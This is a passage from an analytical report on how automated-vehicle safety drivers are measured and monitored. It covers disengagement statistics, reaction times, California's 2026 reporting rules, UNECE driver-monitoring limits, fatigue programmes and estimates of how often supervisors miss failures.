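Waymo's score improved more than tenfold in four years. Better software probably explains much of this, but easier routes, a narrower definition of a disengagement or drivers who intervened less readily would also have raised the score.

### Who decided what counted

In practice, each company decided which takeovers to report. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation study, examined the reports for 2022 and 2023 and found no shared definition of a reportable takeover. Waymo, for example, simulated what would have happened without the takeover and left out cases where the simulation showed no bad outcome.

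Google had used simulation from the start to filter the takeovers it reported. Its first report included 69 driver-initiated takeovers. The company concluded that 13 of them had prevented a collision and that the other 56 also mattered for safety, for instance because the car had misread a traffic light. Filtering is reasonable because it brings the count closer to the number of needed interventions. But outsiders can't check the simulations, and a filtered count isn't comparable with one from a company that reports every takeover. Google's score was about 730 times better than Mercedes-Benz's, and the reports don't show how much of that gap came from the software, the roads or the counting.

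State totals are even harder to interpret. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier study of the 159,840 disengagements reported up to November 2018. Two companies accounted for about 147,000 of them, which the researchers excluded because every human-initiated one was described as "operator takeover". In 2022, Apple filed 73% of the reports. A company joining or leaving the programme could therefore change the state's total far more than any change in the technology.

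The written explanations add little. The DMV gave companies a blank field instead of a list of causes, and the companies filled it with stock phrases. The 8,216 reports for 2022 contain only 238 distinct descriptions. The abstract of *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* had already described the data for 2014 to 2017 as fragmented and pointed out shortcomings in the rules.

### Reaction times in the reports

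Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reaction times in the first year's reports. The DMV defined reaction time as the time from the car alerting the test driver to a technology failure until the driver took manual control. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave precise figures. After system failures, Google's drivers averaged 0.83 seconds over 165 takeovers, and Mercedes-Benz's averaged 0.84 seconds over 487.

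*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, added a second year of data. It covered 5,328 disengagements and 1.1 million miles, and found an average reaction time of 0.85 seconds. The study includes the same first-year reports, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result.

The average is also based on far fewer than 5,328 reaction times. Bosch and GM Cruise reported 44% of the disengagements, but neither appears in the study's comparison of reaction times. One Volkswagen entry gives a reaction time of nearly four hours, which Banerjee and colleagues suspect is an error. Even averaged over all 5,328 disengagements, that entry would add about 2.7 seconds, so the 0.85-second average can't include it.

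Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, whose own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. A simple average of the four manufacturers' figures would be at least 1.40 seconds, so the calculation must give more weight to manufacturers with more takeovers. The slowest manufacturer can then account for at most about 14% of the takeovers. The overall average therefore mostly describes the faster manufacturers and does not show the nearly fourfold difference between the fastest and slowest.

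### Whether quick reactions show alertness

All three averages are well below the 2.72 seconds typical of takeover experiments. Trained drivers might well be that fast. Dixit and colleagues describe the test drivers as "constantly alert", but the reaction times can't establish this.

The main problem is that companies start timing the driver's reaction at the alert. If a car drifts for 2 seconds before its software detects a fault, and the driver then responds in 0.8 seconds, the company reports a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, although the problem lasted 2.8 seconds. By this measure, the operator in the Tempe crash had a reaction time of 0.18 seconds, even though she had spent most of the preceding 6 seconds looking down.

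Some of the California times may also be short because the driver had begun to respond before the alert. On city streets, the most common reaction time in Dixit and colleagues' data was about 0.37 seconds. Drivers in Pipkorn's experiments took nearly twice as long just to glance at the instrument display. Such a short time is good evidence that the driver was ready at that moment, but not that they had been watching for the previous hour.

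Most takeovers happen without an alert, so there is no starting point for measuring reaction time. Drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports, so even perfect records of reaction time would have covered only about one in seven. Failures that the system did not flag and the driver did not notice would not appear in the reports at all.

Rounding removes more information, because several companies reported only an upper bound, such as "less than 1 second". Dixit and colleagues dropped these entries, which left data from two companies. Banerjee and colleagues used the upper limit where a company gave a range, which makes drivers look slower than they were if the entries are accurate. Neither approach can recover the differences between a company's fast and slow responses.

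Companies with similar average takeover times can differ in how often their drivers respond slowly. Dixit and colleagues found no significant difference between the means for Google and Mercedes-Benz, the two companies with precise data, but the standard deviation was 0.53 seconds at Google and 0.90 at Mercedes-Benz. If the times were lognormal, about 3% of Mercedes-Benz's takeovers would have taken longer than 3 seconds, almost five times Google's share of about 0.6%.

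Reaction times also rose as the companies drove more miles. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to growing trust in the automation, and Banerjee and colleagues to declining alertness. Both explanations are plausible, but the relationship is weak. Dixit and colleagues found correlations of 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz, so miles driven accounted for less than 3% of the variation in reaction time. The miles are also company totals, so they don't measure how much experience each driver had. New staff, different roads or a change to the alert could have produced the same trend.

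Finally, a driver can take control quickly and still control the car poorly. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, had 40 volunteers take over in a simulator as the car entered an S-shaped bend. They were told to stay in their lane, but 69% left it. All but one still described their takeover as successful. Maximum drift averaged 3 feet at 55 mph and 6.5 feet at 65 mph.

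### Why the same count can have opposite meanings

The number of disengagements depends on both the car and the driver. If the software fails in a way that needs human action *f* times per mile, the driver misses a share *m* of those failures, and the company also reports *u* unneeded interventions per mile, then

reported disengagements per mile = *f*(1 − *m*) + *u*.

A published score gives only the total. Three hypothetical fleets, each driving 100,000 miles, show what it can hide:

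| Fleet | Failures needing action | Missed | Unneeded takeovers reported | Disengagements reported | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, attentive drivers | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 11,100 |
| Poor software, inattentive drivers | 30 | 21 | 0 | 9 | 11,100 |
| Good software, very cautious drivers | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 1,000 |

The first two fleets have the same score, although one missed 21 times as many failures as the other. The third has the worst score but missed none. A fleet can also appear to improve because its drivers are getting worse at catching failures. If the first fleet's drivers began to miss five failures instead of one, its score would rise from 11,100 to 20,000 miles per disengagement.

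Khan and colleagues note that many drivers had company instructions to disengage whenever they had any doubt. A company could have reported fewer disengagements by telling drivers to wait longer, but this would have made testing more dangerous. Drivers who knew the public was counting their takeovers might also have hesitated without being told to.

Precautionary takeovers also carry some risk. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Waymo test car in Mountain View, California, that had decided to yield to a pedestrian but had not stopped. The driver took over as a precaution and braked, and a vehicle changing lanes behind hit the car. They say the company's report would have given the cause as either a reckless road user or the software's incorrect prediction of someone's behaviour. The choice affects whether the event looks like a fault in the car.

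A correlation between driver-initiated and car-initiated takeovers does not establish that failures make drivers more cautious. Dixit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the two monthly rates and concluded that drivers who experienced more failures trusted the car less and took over more often. But the data came from only two companies. Mercedes-Benz had high rates of both kinds and Google had low rates of both, so pooling their data would produce a correlation even if failures had no effect on drivers' caution. Difficult roads would also raise both rates.

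### California's 2026 rules

On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules that end disengagement reporting. Companies must instead report when a test driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes this as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

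The department's main reason was that disengagements "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies had objected to a draft that would have expanded disengagement reporting. They argued that other measures were more closely connected with safety. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, they also argued that the new category would avoid burdensome overreporting of ordinary deactivations.

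There is a strong case against using disengagements per mile as a score, but a weaker one for discarding the records, because many of their faults came from poor definitions and missing context. Google's finding that 13 of 69 takeovers had prevented a collision was informative, even though it depended on the company's simulations. The department could have kept precautionary takeovers as a separate category, with a common definition, and still published system failures as the main measure.

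The new reports have some advantages. Companies must use a standard electronic format with defined fields, which should make their data easier to compare. They must also report miles travelled, hard-braking events and cases where a driverless vehicle becomes immobilised. A company that applies to change important terms of its driverless testing permit must also report its system failures from the previous year.

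The rules also require test drivers to monitor the surroundings, the vehicle's steering and braking, and the automated system's response to the road, and to be ready to take over immediately. California sets driving-record and training requirements for these drivers too. But none of the new measures shows whether a driver was monitoring anything.

Companies must still begin testing with a safety driver. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones, before moving to the next. Some provisions took effect immediately, and the department is phasing in others over the months after adoption. Any fall in reported events during this period could come from the new definition alone, so it would not show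 that the cars or their drivers had improved.

### What the new reports will leave out

The biggest uncertainty is whether a mistake by working software counts as a malfunction. Khan and colleagues describe a study of more than 2,500 disengagements reported for 2021. It attributed 69% to insufficiencies, such as missing an object or predicting the wrong path for another vehicle, and 14% to faults in the software, hardware or other parts of the system. The rest were unclear or outside the study's scope.

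If companies count only faults, the new reports could omit most of the errors that safety drivers are there to catch. In Tempe, for example, the software failed to predict the pedestrian's path because of how Uber had designed it, not because a component had broken. A broader reading of "degradation" might include such errors, but companies will again be able to decide for themselves what counts unless the department enforces a common interpretation.

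A federal standing order, issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and last revised in June 2025, requires companies to report crashes rather than takeovers. It applies nationwide, including in states that never required disengagement reports. California also asks for copies of these crash reports when a company applies to change its driverless testing permit.

| Event during a test | Old California report | New California report | Federal crash report |
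|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and the driver takes over safely | Yes | Yes | No |
| Working software misjudges a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "malfunction or degradation" | No |
| The driver takes over as a precaution | Depended on the company | No | No |
| The driver takes over out of boredom | Depended on the company | No | No |
| The driver misses a failure but nothing is hit | No | No | No |
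| The driver misses a failure and the car crashes | Only if the driver also took over | Only if the driver also takes over because of a system failure | Yes, if the crash meets the order's criteria |

The federal reports can therefore reveal some missed interventions that California's takeover reports leave out, but only after a crash. They do not show how many similar failures a driver caught, or how many passed without harm.

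Leaving out precautionary and boredom-driven takeovers will make the California data more useful for tracking system failures but less useful for studying how safety drivers behave. Researchers will not be able to tell whether drivers are becoming more cautious, or estimate what share of their interventions were needed. Hard-braking events may include some late takeovers, but the department dropped a proposed requirement to explain the cause of each braking event. A hard stop could therefore mean that the driver noticed a hazard late, reacted early but too strongly, or did nothing while the car braked by itself.

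## Using the measurements to keep drivers alert

A camera can trigger a warning within seconds of a driver looking away, whereas public reports arrive long after the drive. Someone has to set the threshold for the warning and decide what happens if the driver ignores it. A threshold that is too strict causes constant false alarms, while one that is too lax triggers the warning too late to prevent a crash.

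### From a warning to a stop

The most detailed public rules are for Level 2 cars that people buy. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, requires these cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The eyes must be on something relevant to driving, and the dashboard doesn't count. Above 10 km/h, the car must respond no later than these times:

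| Response | After the driver looks away | After the driver lets go of the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request to look or hold the wheel | 5 s | 5 s (10 s if the eyes are still on the road) |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s (20 s) |
| Order to take control | 13 s | – |
| Car begins to bring itself to a stop | 18 s | 25 s (30 s) |

Manufacturers can warn drivers sooner or skip steps, but a car at 100 km/h could still travel 139 metres before the first request to look at the road and 500 metres before it had to begin to stop.

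The previous rules were much weaker. Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, describes them in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2024). Cars had to check only whether the driver was holding the wheel. If the driver let go, the car showed a warning after 15 seconds, sounded an alarm after 30 and switched off the assistance after a minute.

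Under the newer rules, an inattentive driver could still go unwarned. A driver counts as attentive again after looking back at the road for a minimum time, which the manufacturer can set as low as 0.2 seconds. If a car did no other checks, someone who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 would spend 96% of the drive looking away without a warning. The regulation therefore also requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances away, but lets them choose the method. The AttenD algorithm would detect this driver's inattention during the first glance away.

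A revision called the 01 series became binding on 26 September 2025, according to the United Nations (2025). It allows hands-off driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h. UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), which member countries adopted with some changes, sets the time limit for looking away at 5 seconds up to 60 km/h, falling steadily to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. If the driver looks back after a warning but looks away again almost immediately, the car must repeat the warning without waiting for the full limit.

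The proposed 01 series also has a stricter lockout, a period in which the driver cannot use the assistance. Under the original rules, a car had to lock out the driver after it had twice stopped because the driver didn't respond, and restarting the car ended the lockout. Under the proposal, one such stop leads to a lockout, as do two orders to take control, or three stronger requests within half an hour. The lockout lasts at least 30 minutes with the car running, and restarting the car doesn't end it.

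### The EU limits and Euro NCAP

The EU has separate rules for distraction warnings, which apply whether or not the car is assisting the driver. According to Mütze, at speeds above 50 km/h the car must warn a distracted driver after 3.5 seconds, or 5 seconds in exceptional situations. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds.

| Rule | Speed | Longest look away before a warning | Distance travelled |
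|---|---|---|---|
| UN, original version | 130 km/h | 5 s | 181 m |
| UN, 01 proposal, hands off | 60 km/h | 5 s | 83 m |
| UN, 01 proposal, hands off | 130 km/h | 3.5 s | 126 m |
| EU distraction warning | 40 km/h | 6 s | 67 m |
| EU distraction warning | 130 km/h | 3.5 s | 126 m |

Mütze objects that the EU lets drivers look away longest at the speeds typical in towns, where pedestrians and cyclists are most common. The EU rules also require cars to detect only looks towards the lap or feet, so a driver reading a phone mounted on the dashboard might never get a warning. Mütze wanted the UN rules to set a limit of 2 seconds rather than 5, citing the doubled crash risk discussed earlier.

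In the Tempe crash, the operator looked down 6 seconds before impact, and the car had to start braking hard by about 1.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. A warning after 5 seconds of looking down would have come too late. A warning after 3.5 seconds would have given the operator 1.4 seconds to look up and brake, which is possible but leaves little margin.

The rules might have helped more 23.5 minutes before the crash, when the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds. If the automation was on, a car following the 01 proposal would have begun stopping within 18 seconds unless she responded to its warnings. If she had not responded, the lockout would still have been in force at the time of the crash.

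Regulators wrote these limits for car owners, and a developer can set stricter ones for its safety drivers. The automatic stop is harder to copy, because a prototype that pulls over when its driver stops responding relies on the software the driver was there to supervise.

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, instead has the manufacturer declare how long a driver must look away before its system classes the behaviour as a long distraction (*Driver Monitoring Test Procedure*, 2026). Testers then check the manufacturer's claims. Euro NCAP may also review how drivers react to the system on real roads, and can withhold points if a feature has serious problems with driver acceptance. This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid needless warnings.

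Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings* reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts used to earn two points and can earn up to 25 from 2026.

### Waymo's proposed fatigue programme

A company that employs its drivers has more options than a carmaker because it can phone them, change their shifts or send someone to collect the car. The Waymo paper by Favaro and colleagues proposes 20 measures against fatigue for use before, during and after a drive. It gives no figures for how many alarms or breaks these measures produced, or for any drop in the number of failures drivers missed.

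When specialists start or resume supervising, they rate their sleepiness over the previous five minutes on the 9-point scale. A rating of 6 (some signs of sleepiness) or higher is a cue to consider a break. They then rate themselves again, and a supervisor can step in if the rating hasn't improved.

The break is not automatic, so people can use their judgement, but specialists may also feel pressure to carry on. Favaro and colleagues say employers should not use these ratings to judge performance, because specialists would then report being more alert than they were. They also suggest giving tired specialists useful work off the road. But specialists who are often badly fatigued may face retraining or lose permission to supervise, so some may still hesitate to give a high fatigue rating.

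When a camera system detects signs of fatigue, it alerts the specialist with signals such as a tone, a vibrating seat and a flashing light. It also sends the video to several remote raters, who independently judge it on a five-level drowsiness scale. Eye closures of 2 seconds or more are a sign that someone is "very drowsy", and closures of over 4 seconds suggest they may be falling asleep.

The raters also check other specialists at intervals. They don't know which videos the camera has flagged, so they can't simply agree with it. If a rater spots severe fatigue during a routine check, a supervisor acts immediately and other raters confirm the judgement afterwards. A specialist's own report of severe fatigue takes priority over the raters' opinions.

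When flagged videos are mixed with routine ones, raters see mostly alert people, so they face a vigilance task of their own and may become reluctant to report drowsiness. The paper recommends testing raters on videos whose correct ratings are well established and regularly checking how well the raters agree.

**Interactive tasks.** If a specialist has had little to do for a while, the car can play a spoken question, which the specialist might answer by pressing a particular button on the steering wheel. The timing varies so that experienced specialists can't predict the next prompt. Specialists can ignore any prompt when they need to focus on the road. A missed prompt may trigger another, and missing the second may lead to a call from support staff, a check of the video or, in serious cases, an instruction to pull over.

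Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks improve alertness only briefly. The type of question may also matter. Favaro and colleagues give the example of a question about current driving conditions, but in Mishler and Chen's experiment, general-knowledge questions reduced missed hazards and questions about the road did not. Waymo's prompts also test whether the specialist is responding, so they could be useful even if they don't improve alertness.

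**Breaks and shifts.** Specialists can take extra breaks when they choose, and supervisors can offer one after a camera alert or several missed prompts. When shift times have to change, the paper recommends moving them later rather than earlier, for example by two hours a day, which is easier on sleep.

The car gives a second alert if the specialist may have taken over by accident. Its software checks the car's speed, whether the specialist used a button or a pedal, and what they did before and after taking over. In an emergency, it can hold back the alert to avoid distracting the specialist while they're driving. If the specialist doesn't respond, the car can notify support staff.

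A second specialist can't replace these measures, according to Favaro and colleagues. The second person has a poor view of the driver's face, may be busy with other work, and can get tired too. Waymo's discussions with specialists also revealed social pressures. Some took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague, and specialists tended to time their breaks to suit the other person.

### Why most drowsiness alarms can be wrong

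Even an accurate camera can produce mostly false alarms, because drivers are alert most of the time. Suppose the camera checks drivers 10,000 times and they are drowsy in 1% of the checks. It detects 90% of the drowsy cases (its sensitivity) and correctly identifies 95% of the alert ones (its specificity).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsy | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Alert | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

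Only 90 of the 585 alarms (about 15%) are correct. If the system checked once a minute during an eight-hour shift, it would give about 24 false alarms and 4 correct ones. A driver could reasonably start to ignore the alarms.

Some drivers would get far more false alarms than others. For example, a driver whose eyelids naturally sit low might set off the alarm repeatedly. Comparing each driver's readings with their own baseline would help, as long as the system did not record that baseline while the driver was tired.

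The share of correct alarms also depends on the time of day. If drivers are drowsy in 10% of checks late at night, 67% of the same camera's alarms during those hours are correct. A supervisor should therefore take an alarm at 4 a.m. more seriously than one at 10 a.m., even if the readings are identical.

Raising the specificity to 99.1% would make about half of the daytime alarms correct. Having people check the video is cheaper. If three raters, each as accurate as the camera, vote on every alarm and their errors are independent, the majority would confirm about 87 of the 90 correct alarms but only 4 of the 495 false ones, so 96% of the confirmed alarms would be correct.

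That result is too optimistic because the raters are all watching the same face. Suppose half of the false alarms come from drivers who would look drowsy to anyone, perhaps because they are squinting into the sun. The raters would confirm all of those, so only about 26% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. Adding raters would barely help. A different kind of evidence, such as a driver missing a prompt, would help more.

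Prompts used alone have the same problem. If alert drivers miss 5% of prompts and drowsy drivers miss 40%, only about 7% of first misses come from drowsy drivers. Waiting for two misses in a row raises that share to 39%, again assuming independent errors. But only 16% of drowsy drivers would miss both prompts, so this rule can't be the main way to find them.

How accurate an alarm needs to be depends on the action it triggers. A false alarm does little harm if it plays a quiet tone, but it could cause a crash if it stops a car on a motorway. It therefore makes sense to warn the driver on weak evidence and to require stronger evidence before ending a shift. An unresponsive driver is an exception, because there may not be time to wait for raters to agree.

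### Whether warnings change what drivers do

A warning can get a driver to look at the road without making them a better supervisor. In the Volvo experiments, reminders got drivers to look at the road, but some still crashed. AttenD's vibrating seat did not bring drivers' eyes back to the road any faster.

Telling drivers where to look may help more. Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness*, tested this on 12 people in a simulated Level 3 car. During takeovers, another vehicle sometimes approached the driver's blind spot. The display then drew a red box around the side mirror for 4 seconds, either flashing five times a second or still. Each driver also did takeovers without any box. Drivers were less likely to hit the other vehicle with the flashing box.

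The study had only 12 drivers, with an average age of 26, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The method could help a safety driver who takes over for one reason and overlooks another vehicle, but it can't point out hazards that the car's software has missed.

Warnings could also come before a driver is visibly inattentive. In a separate experiment with 32 people, Han and colleagues used machine learning to predict how well drivers would take over after playing Tetris. The best-performing model used data from the 11 seconds before the takeover. Changes in the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, were the most useful signal, followed by heart rate. These participants were free to ignore the road, so the model would need testing on people whose job is to watch the road.

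Evidence from everyday driving suggests that the safeguards in older cars did not keep drivers attentive. Mütze cites a 2021 study by Dunn and colleagues in which experienced users of driver assistance were almost twice as likely to be distracted with it on as when they drove manually. Part of that difference may arise because people use the assistance on easy roads, where they may be more willing to pick up a phone. Mütze also cites Reagan and colleagues (2021), who found that the longer drivers had used the assistance, the more likely they were to let go of the wheel or handle a phone. This is better evidence that drivers change with experience, but it doesn't show whether they were responding to the automation or to its weak warnings.

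Lockouts give drivers a stronger reason to pay attention by taking away assistance they enjoy. This makes sense for a car owner who is using a phone, but it is a worse response to sleepiness, because a drowsy owner who keeps going must then do all the driving. A bored safety driver might even welcome a lockout as a chance to drive. A developer should therefore replace the driver or end the drive for fatigue, and investigate the cause for distraction.

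Countries' adoption of these rules isn't evidence that they work. When UN delegates discussed a further revision, the 02 series, in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the head of the drafting group replied that each revision added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems. The chair said safety data would be welcome. Countries adopted the 02 series that June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*.

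### Attentive drivers or satisfied sensors

Drivers who learn what the sensor measures can avoid warnings without paying attention. Mütze reports that in some cars the sensor registers a weight on the steering wheel as the driver's hands. The UNECE proposal for the 01 series requires systems to guard against drivers who only nudge the wheel when asked to hold it. It also requires a warning if the driver's gaze hasn't moved for a long time, which can be a sign of daydreaming.

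Drivers could also adapt without meaning to cheat. Someone who gets a warning after every 5-second look at the navigation screen may come to look back after 4 seconds. Two drivers could then show the same improvement for different reasons:

| Looks away per 10 hours | First week | Later: more attentive | Later: timing the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 seconds | 100 | 40 | 135 |
| Over 5 seconds (triggers a warning) | 40 | 5 | 5 |

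Both drivers trigger 88% fewer warnings. The first has cut the number of looks lasting 2 seconds or more from 140 to 45. The second still makes 140, but most are now just short enough to avoid a warning. The second driver's shorter looks are a small improvement, because very long looks are the most dangerous, but a company that counted only warnings would greatly overestimate it.

A company can tell the two apart by recording every glance, including those that don't trigger a warning. If drivers are timing their glances away from the road to stay under the limit, the lengths of those glances will cluster just below it, and their looks back at the road may be very short. Varying the limit without telling drivers would make the limit harder to learn, though drivers might find the warnings unfair.

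Glance records can't directly detect a wandering mind, as the original UNECE regulation acknowledges. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), ETSC objects to the 02 series on the same grounds, because it lets the car do more by itself while relying mainly on the driver's gaze. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a May 2026 proposal would add an assessment of how the driver's gaze changes and a 3-second limit on looks at the dashboard. Both additions would make the monitoring stricter, but neither would measure what the driver had understood.

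To find out whether monitoring makes safety drivers better at their job, a developer needs a test that doesn't rely on the monitoring system's readings. The developer could give some drivers warnings and silently record the same readings for others. After several weeks, both groups could face staged failures in a simulator or take the paused-recording test described earlier. If the warned drivers triggered fewer warnings but caught no more failures than the others, they would have learned to avoid warnings without getting better at supervising the vehicle.

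## Calculating the reliability of a driver supervising automation

A developer can stage failures to measure how often a safety driver misses them. To estimate the danger to the public, the developer also needs to know how often the software fails. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) treats the car and its safety driver as one system and multiplies the two rates.

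### Combining the driver and the car

The basic equation is

unmitigated failures per mile = *f* × *m*,

where *f* is the number of failures needing human action per mile and *m* is the miss probability. If the software fails once every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 1% of those failures, one failure goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles.

Many uncorrected failures do no harm, for example when a car drifts into an empty lane. If a share *h* of them end in a crash, the rate of crashes from uncorrected failures is *f* × *m* × *h*. The developer has to add crashes with other causes separately, such as another motorist running into the car or a safety driver losing control after an unneeded intervention.

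A driver can miss a failure by not noticing that they need to act, by noticing but responding too late, or by responding in time but wrongly. Let *n* be the share of failures that the driver doesn't notice, *l* the share of noticed failures in which the response is late, and *w* the share of timely responses that are wrong. The driver succeeds only by avoiding all three errors, so

*m* = 1 − (1 − *n*)(1 − *l*)(1 − *w*).

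With *n* at 5%, *l* at 10% and *w* at 4%, the driver fails to notice 5% of failures, responds late to 9.5% and responds wrongly to 3.4%, so the probability of a miss is about 18%. Halving *l* would cut it to about 13%, while halving *w* would cut it only to 16%.

Most experiments measure only one of these probabilities. A takeover request removes the driver's need to notice the failure, so experiments with requests mainly provide evidence about *l*. That probability depends on the time budget, so a driver has a different *l* for each kind of failure. Supervising automation seems to raise *l*. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with Level 2 automation than when driving manually. Ineffective responses can also be common. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic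 Accident Reconstruction*, most drivers failed to override needless braking.

Noticing has to mean recognising the need to act, because drivers in the Volvo test-track experiments hit objects they had seen. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor et al., 2021) reports that 77% of the drivers who crashed said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. Some never put their hands on the wheel. A company that estimated *n* from a gaze camera would have put it close to zero for most of the drivers who crashed.

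### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman and Osyk argue that *f* and *m* are linked, because a driver who rarely sees a failure becomes worse at catching one. They divide automation into five regions of "supervisability":

| Region | How often the automation fails | What this means for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constantly and dangerously | The car isn't fit for public roads, so the test should stop |
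| 2 | Moderately often | The driver expects trouble and stays attentive, but may respond badly or tire |
| 3 | Infrequently | The driver may lose focus while failures are still common enough to be dangerous |
| 4 | Very infrequently, and the car detects most of its failures | Even a fairly disengaged driver may cope if alerts come early enough |
| 5 | Almost never | The driver is there in case this belief is wrong, and is very hard to evaluate |

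They call the third region the "valley of degraded supervision". An illustrative case shows how better software could make testing in this region more dangerous. The working time is based on an assumed average speed of 25 mph and a 40-hour week.

| Failures needing action | Working time between failures | Miss probability | Unmitigated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 week | 1% | 1 per 100,000 miles |
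| 1 per 10,000 miles | 10 weeks | 20% | 1 per 50,000 miles |
| 1 per 1,000,000 miles | About 20 years | 50% | 1 per 2,000,000 miles |

From the first row to the second, failures become 10 times rarer but the driver becomes 20 times as likely to miss one, so uncorrected failures double. By the third row, the software fails so rarely that it hardly matters if the driver misses half of its failures.

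These miss probabilities are invented, and Koopman and Osyk's curves are hypothetical too. Nobody has measured a safety driver's miss probability across this range.

The arithmetic still limits where a valley could be. A tenfold drop in failures can make the public less safe only if the driver's probability of missing a failure rises more than tenfold. That is possible only for drivers who initially catch more than 90% of failures. The valley must also end by the time the software fails less than once per 100,000 miles, because at that rate even a driver who misses every failure leaves the public no worse off than in the first row.

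A bad software update could be worse than anything in the table. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a trend towards fewer failures does not guarantee that each new version is an improvement. Suppose drivers are used to software that fails once per million miles, and an update makes it fail once per 10,000. Until they adapt, they might still miss half the failures, leaving one uncorrected every 20,000 miles.

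Koopman and Osyk therefore say that a safety case, a structured argument that testing is safe enough, should show that the driver is alert and can respond in time, that the driver handles failures adequately, and that the software's failures are of a kind and frequency that a person can supervise. They also say a developer should revisit the argument as the software matures. On their account, supervision most needs tightening after months without trouble, when a developer may be tempted to relax it.

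### Evidence that people miss rarer failures

The most detailed data on hazard rarity come from people watching road videos. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed online participants dashcam clips lasting a third of a second. Participants reported whether each clip contained a hazard requiring a response, and then learned whether they were right. For one group, hazards appeared in 50% of clips in one session and 4% in another. For a second group, the rates were 10% and 1%.

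| Clips with a hazard | Share of hazards missed | Hazards missed per 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.2% | 91 |
| 4% | 39.7% | 16 |
| 10% | 36.6% | 37 |
| 1% | 56.9% | 6 |

Participants missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rare, mainly because they became more reluctant to report them. Warning half of the second group about this effect made no significant difference, so telling safety drivers that they tend to miss rare failures may not help much.

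The last column shows no valley, because the total number of missed hazards fell each time, but this experiment could not have found one. Participants already missed 18.2% of hazards at 50% prevalence, so their miss rate could have risen at most 5.5-fold, while hazards became 12.5 times rarer. A professional who watches the road continuously may start with a much lower miss rate, which could then rise by a larger factor. The 56.9% miss rate is also imprecise, because each of the 32 participants saw only five hazards in that session.

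Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined the results with danger ratings from 48 other drivers to test whether drivers miss even the most dangerous hazards more often when hazards are rare. Participants missed these hazards less often overall than less dangerous ones, but still missed them at least twice as often at 4% prevalence as at 50%.

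The effect of rarity on misses seems to depend on feedback. When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling participants whether each answer was right, the miss rates were 23.6% and 26.6%, which did not differ significantly, although Song and Wolfe's reanalysis still found a small effect of rarity. Safety drivers who leave the car alone and see that it handles the situation learn that waiting was right, but those who take over may never learn whether they needed to. Showing drivers replays of their unneeded interventions might make them more reluctant to step in. Also showing them the failures they missed could counteract this, but nobody has tested either idea on safety drivers.

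Drivers may also respond more slowly when hazards are rarer. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* compares two of its experiments in which a warning sounded just as a hazard appeared. Participants took 0.28 seconds to respond when every video contained a hazard and 1.67 seconds when only half did. The experiments differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

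Safety drivers relax largely because the automation usually deals with hazards, and video clips don't reproduce that condition. Experiments in which people supervise automated displays come closer. In Sibley, Devlin and colleagues' *Near-Perfect Automation* (2021), 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, overlooking one target and raising one false alarm. Of the participants, 34% caught the overlooked target and 67% caught the false alarm.

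This suggests a miss probability of about 66% for a silent failure in a system that otherwise works perfectly. It also suggests how complacency might reinforce itself. Trust rose among participants who didn't detect the failures, because they had no reason to think anything had gone wrong. A safety driver who misses a harmless failure may likewise become more confident in the car.

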